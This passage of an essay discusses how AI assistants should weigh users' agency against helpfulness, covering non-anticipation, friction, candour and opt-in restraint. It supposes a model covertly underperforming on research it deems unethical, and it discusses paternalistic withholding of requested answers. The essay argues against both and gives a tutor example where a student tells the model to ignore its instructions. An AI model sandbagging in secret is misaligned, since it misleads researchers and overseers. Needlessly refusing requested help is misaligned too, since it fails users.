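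expected approval of a + Σ wᵢ f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is how valuable and achievable goal i would be after the action. The weight wᵢ is 1 unless the action lowers f(gᵢ), in which case it is a penalty. For example, a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 9 and lower the other to 3. A plain sum rises from 10 to 12, but with a penalty weight of 0.2 on the damaged goal, the total is 9 + 0.6 = 9.6, so the agency term is higher without the action.

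Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person choosing 10,000 times between four options that were equally rewarding in the long run. When only chance changed how much the person valued each option, the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most, and that nudged the options' values by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. One option came to dominate, because small nudges in the same direction add up while random changes partly cancel out. The researchers built the nudge into the simulation, so the result shows what such a feedback loop could do, but not whether real assistants create one.

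Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, also reject the assumption that people's goals are stable and exist before they talk to an AI system. They want developers to judge an assistant by its effects within the relationship a user forms with it. In such a relationship, a user's immediate wellbeing can conflict with their long-term wellbeing, and AI companionship can conflict with human bonds. The relationship can also threaten the user's autonomy. The paper gives good reasons not to train only on ratings of single conversations, but a developer would have to decide how to resolve these conflicts before training on anything else.

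### What developers have written down

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it calls a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to optimise for engagement or reliance. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, though some people do. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere.

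OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2025, it added a section telling them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The first version, from May 2024, includes an example about who decides how a student learns. A company sets up a maths tutor that gives hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the company's instructions take priority over the student's.

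Under these rules, an assistant should not cultivate dependence, but it doesn't have to make ordinary tasks harder. Edelman and colleagues object that rules in ordinary language don't define what a value is, so the model has to interpret what a phrase like "endorse on reflection" requires in each case. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution.

### What an agent may do without being asked

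Non-anticipation, which Winnicott favoured, allows an assistant to write a whole letter if someone has asked for it. Designers of agents have tended instead to treat accurate prediction as permission to act. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict when someone would take an action and take it for them. Schiller and colleagues discuss a definition by Iason Gabriel and others in which an assistant acts within its user's expectations, avoids surprising them, and asks before it acts in a new way. This prevents unpleasant surprises, but it restricts the agent less over time, because once the agent has answered the man's friend ten times, nobody will be surprised when it does so again.

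One way to write a stricter rule is to count the loss of initiative as a cost. If an agent predicts correctly with probability p, it should act unasked only if:

pB − (1 − p)C > A

B is the benefit of a correct guess, C is the harm of a wrong one, and A is what the person loses by not starting the action. Better prediction removes C but leaves A unchanged. For a $300 refund on a television, A is close to nothing. For a reply to the friend, B may be a few minutes saved, while A includes the man's chance to decide how to treat his friend. The table shows how an agent might handle the two cases.

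| | Refund on a television | Friend's request for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Check the shop's price-match policy | Find the dates and amounts of the earlier loans |
| Suggest | Mention that $300 is available | Mention the request without proposing an answer |
| Do | File the claim if he has given a standing instruction | Wait for him to decide, then help as he asks |

A standing instruction to claim every refund is compatible with non-anticipation because it is a request made in advance. Preparing work before the person asks is mostly harmless if they see the results only when they ask, though an agent that reads everything reduces their privacy. A finished draft that appears beside a friend's message is closer to a suggestion, because the person has to decide whether to reject it before they have thought of their own reply.

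The non-anticipation rule can fail people who don't know they need help, like the algebra pupil who made 13 errors in a row without realizing he was lost. It would also be absurd for an agent to follow the rule by staying silent when it noticed a likely fraud or a tax deadline. A warning solves most such cases because it supplies the missing fact and lets the person decide how to respond.

There is little direct evidence for non-anticipation. The trials of friction tested how assistants should respond once someone had a task to do, not whether they should start one. The adults in Leonard's puzzle experiment both stepped in unasked and solved the puzzles. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to compare children who got the same complete help with and without asking for it.

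### Paternalism, mistakes and lost users

An adult who asks for a finished letter and gets hints has good reason to object. Defenders of restraint reply, correctly, that developers can't be neutral because every alignment target shapes people, including one based on ratings. That gives developers a reason to choose the target carefully, but not a right to override requests.

The objection has much less force against non-anticipation, because an agent that waits to be asked doesn't refuse any request. It also has little force against candour. If the assistant reminds the man that it has heard only his side and then writes the message, he still gets what he asked for. The objection is strongest against making people work for help, because a developer needs some authority to do that. A school has some authority over how its students do their coursework, and a firm has some over how it trains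 its accountants, but a company that sells a general assistant to the public has no comparable authority over its users.

Mitelut and colleagues would have AI systems judge how actions affect human agency, because people may not notice that they are losing it. They concede that AI systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that pursue the goals people choose. If so, a target meant to protect people's agency could justify taking that agency away.

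A developer with the authority to withhold answers would still often guess wrong about who wants to learn. Let p be the share of people asking for a spreadsheet formula who do, L the benefit of a hint to each of them, and C its cost to everyone else. Hints by default help on balance only if:

pL > (1 − p)C

If one in ten users wants to learn, and withholding the formula helps a learner four times as much as it hurts anyone else, the average gain per user (0.1 × 4 = 0.4) is smaller than the average loss (0.9 × 1 = 0.9), so it is better to give the formula. Withholding it is also hardest on people with little energy to spare, such as the woman with chronic fatigue. An assistant could instead give the formula and offer to explain it, which would barely inconvenience the others, although a trainee with a deadline may ignore the offer.

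Users may also leave for an easier product. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, more than half chose the sycophantic assistant. People who switch to a more flattering assistant may end up worse off than before. If each person who leaves loses three times what each person who stays gains, restraint does good overall only when fewer than a quarter leave.

Restraint doesn't always put people off. Liang and colleagues' participants liked the hindsight-trained chatbot almost as much before they knew the outcome, and most of Ellis and colleagues' programmers preferred the assistant that suggested less. In the trial across 19 universities, students' satisfaction with their courses didn't clearly change. But those users got more accurate advice, fewer interruptions or tools designed by their instructors, so the results don't show that paying customers would stay with an assistant that made them work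 harder for the same letter.

### Telling people when help is limited

An assistant that holds back for a user's benefit could also deceive them. If it can solve a problem but offers only a vague hint, the user can't tell whether it is teaching, refusing or unable to do better, and neither can a developer testing it.

Covert underperformance would be a harmful form of friction. Suppose a model has learned to treat a certain kind of research as unethical and, without saying so, produces weaker work on it than it could. The researchers may mistake the poor results for the model's best work and draw false conclusions. An open refusal would at least let them look for help elsewhere.

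By the same standard, an assistant may decline to write the accountant's formula, but it shouldn't pretend that it can't. It could tell her that it is giving only the first step because her training course asked for hints, and that she can see the rest if the course allows it. Similarly, an assistant that makes a user wait ten minutes to reconsider should say so, and not claim to be thinking.

Training is another reason for openness. If developers reward a model for hiding its abilities whenever it judges that doing so is good for someone, it might start hiding them in other situations too. This is conjecture, but developers can avoid the risk by rewarding restraint only when the model discloses it.

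Friction can change what people do even when they know about it. People can switch off or work around a restriction they know about, but Su and colleagues' engage-to-unlock group knew about the restriction and still copied less.

### Defaults, opt-in modes and goals that users set

A developer can make restraint the default, offer it as a mode like ChatGPT's study mode, or let users say which abilities they want to keep. A default reaches people who would never look for a setting, but it burdens everyone who has no reason to want it. An opt-in mode avoids that burden but probably attracts mainly people who already intend to make an effort.

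Users should be the ones to set the goals, and doing so lets them choose how much the assistant holds back on each task. The woman with chronic fatigue could hand over every billing dispute and still write her own letters to friends. The accountant could ask for hints with spreadsheets until she qualifies, and for finished answers to everything else. But people set goals when they are calm and want to escape them when they are busy. A setting the accountant couldn't change would bind her even when she might have good reason to change it, but one she could change without thinking would give her little support. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could check with her once. If she wanted a formula at ten at night, it could remind her that she had asked to learn this, ask whether she still wanted the answer, and give it to her if she did.

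Different kinds of restraint can have different defaults. Candour is a good default because it gives people information without withholding help. Waiting to be asked is a good default for messages and decisions that involve someone's relationships or values, provided the assistant can still give warnings. The assistant should ask for extra effort on ordinary tasks only when this serves a goal the user has set, or when a teacher or employer with a legitimate say in what the user learns wants it. Under these defaults, the assistant would draft a refusal for the man with the insistent friend as soon as he asked, and remind him that it had heard only his side. If he had said in January that he wanted to get better at refusing people, the assistant would first ask him to write a sentence himself.
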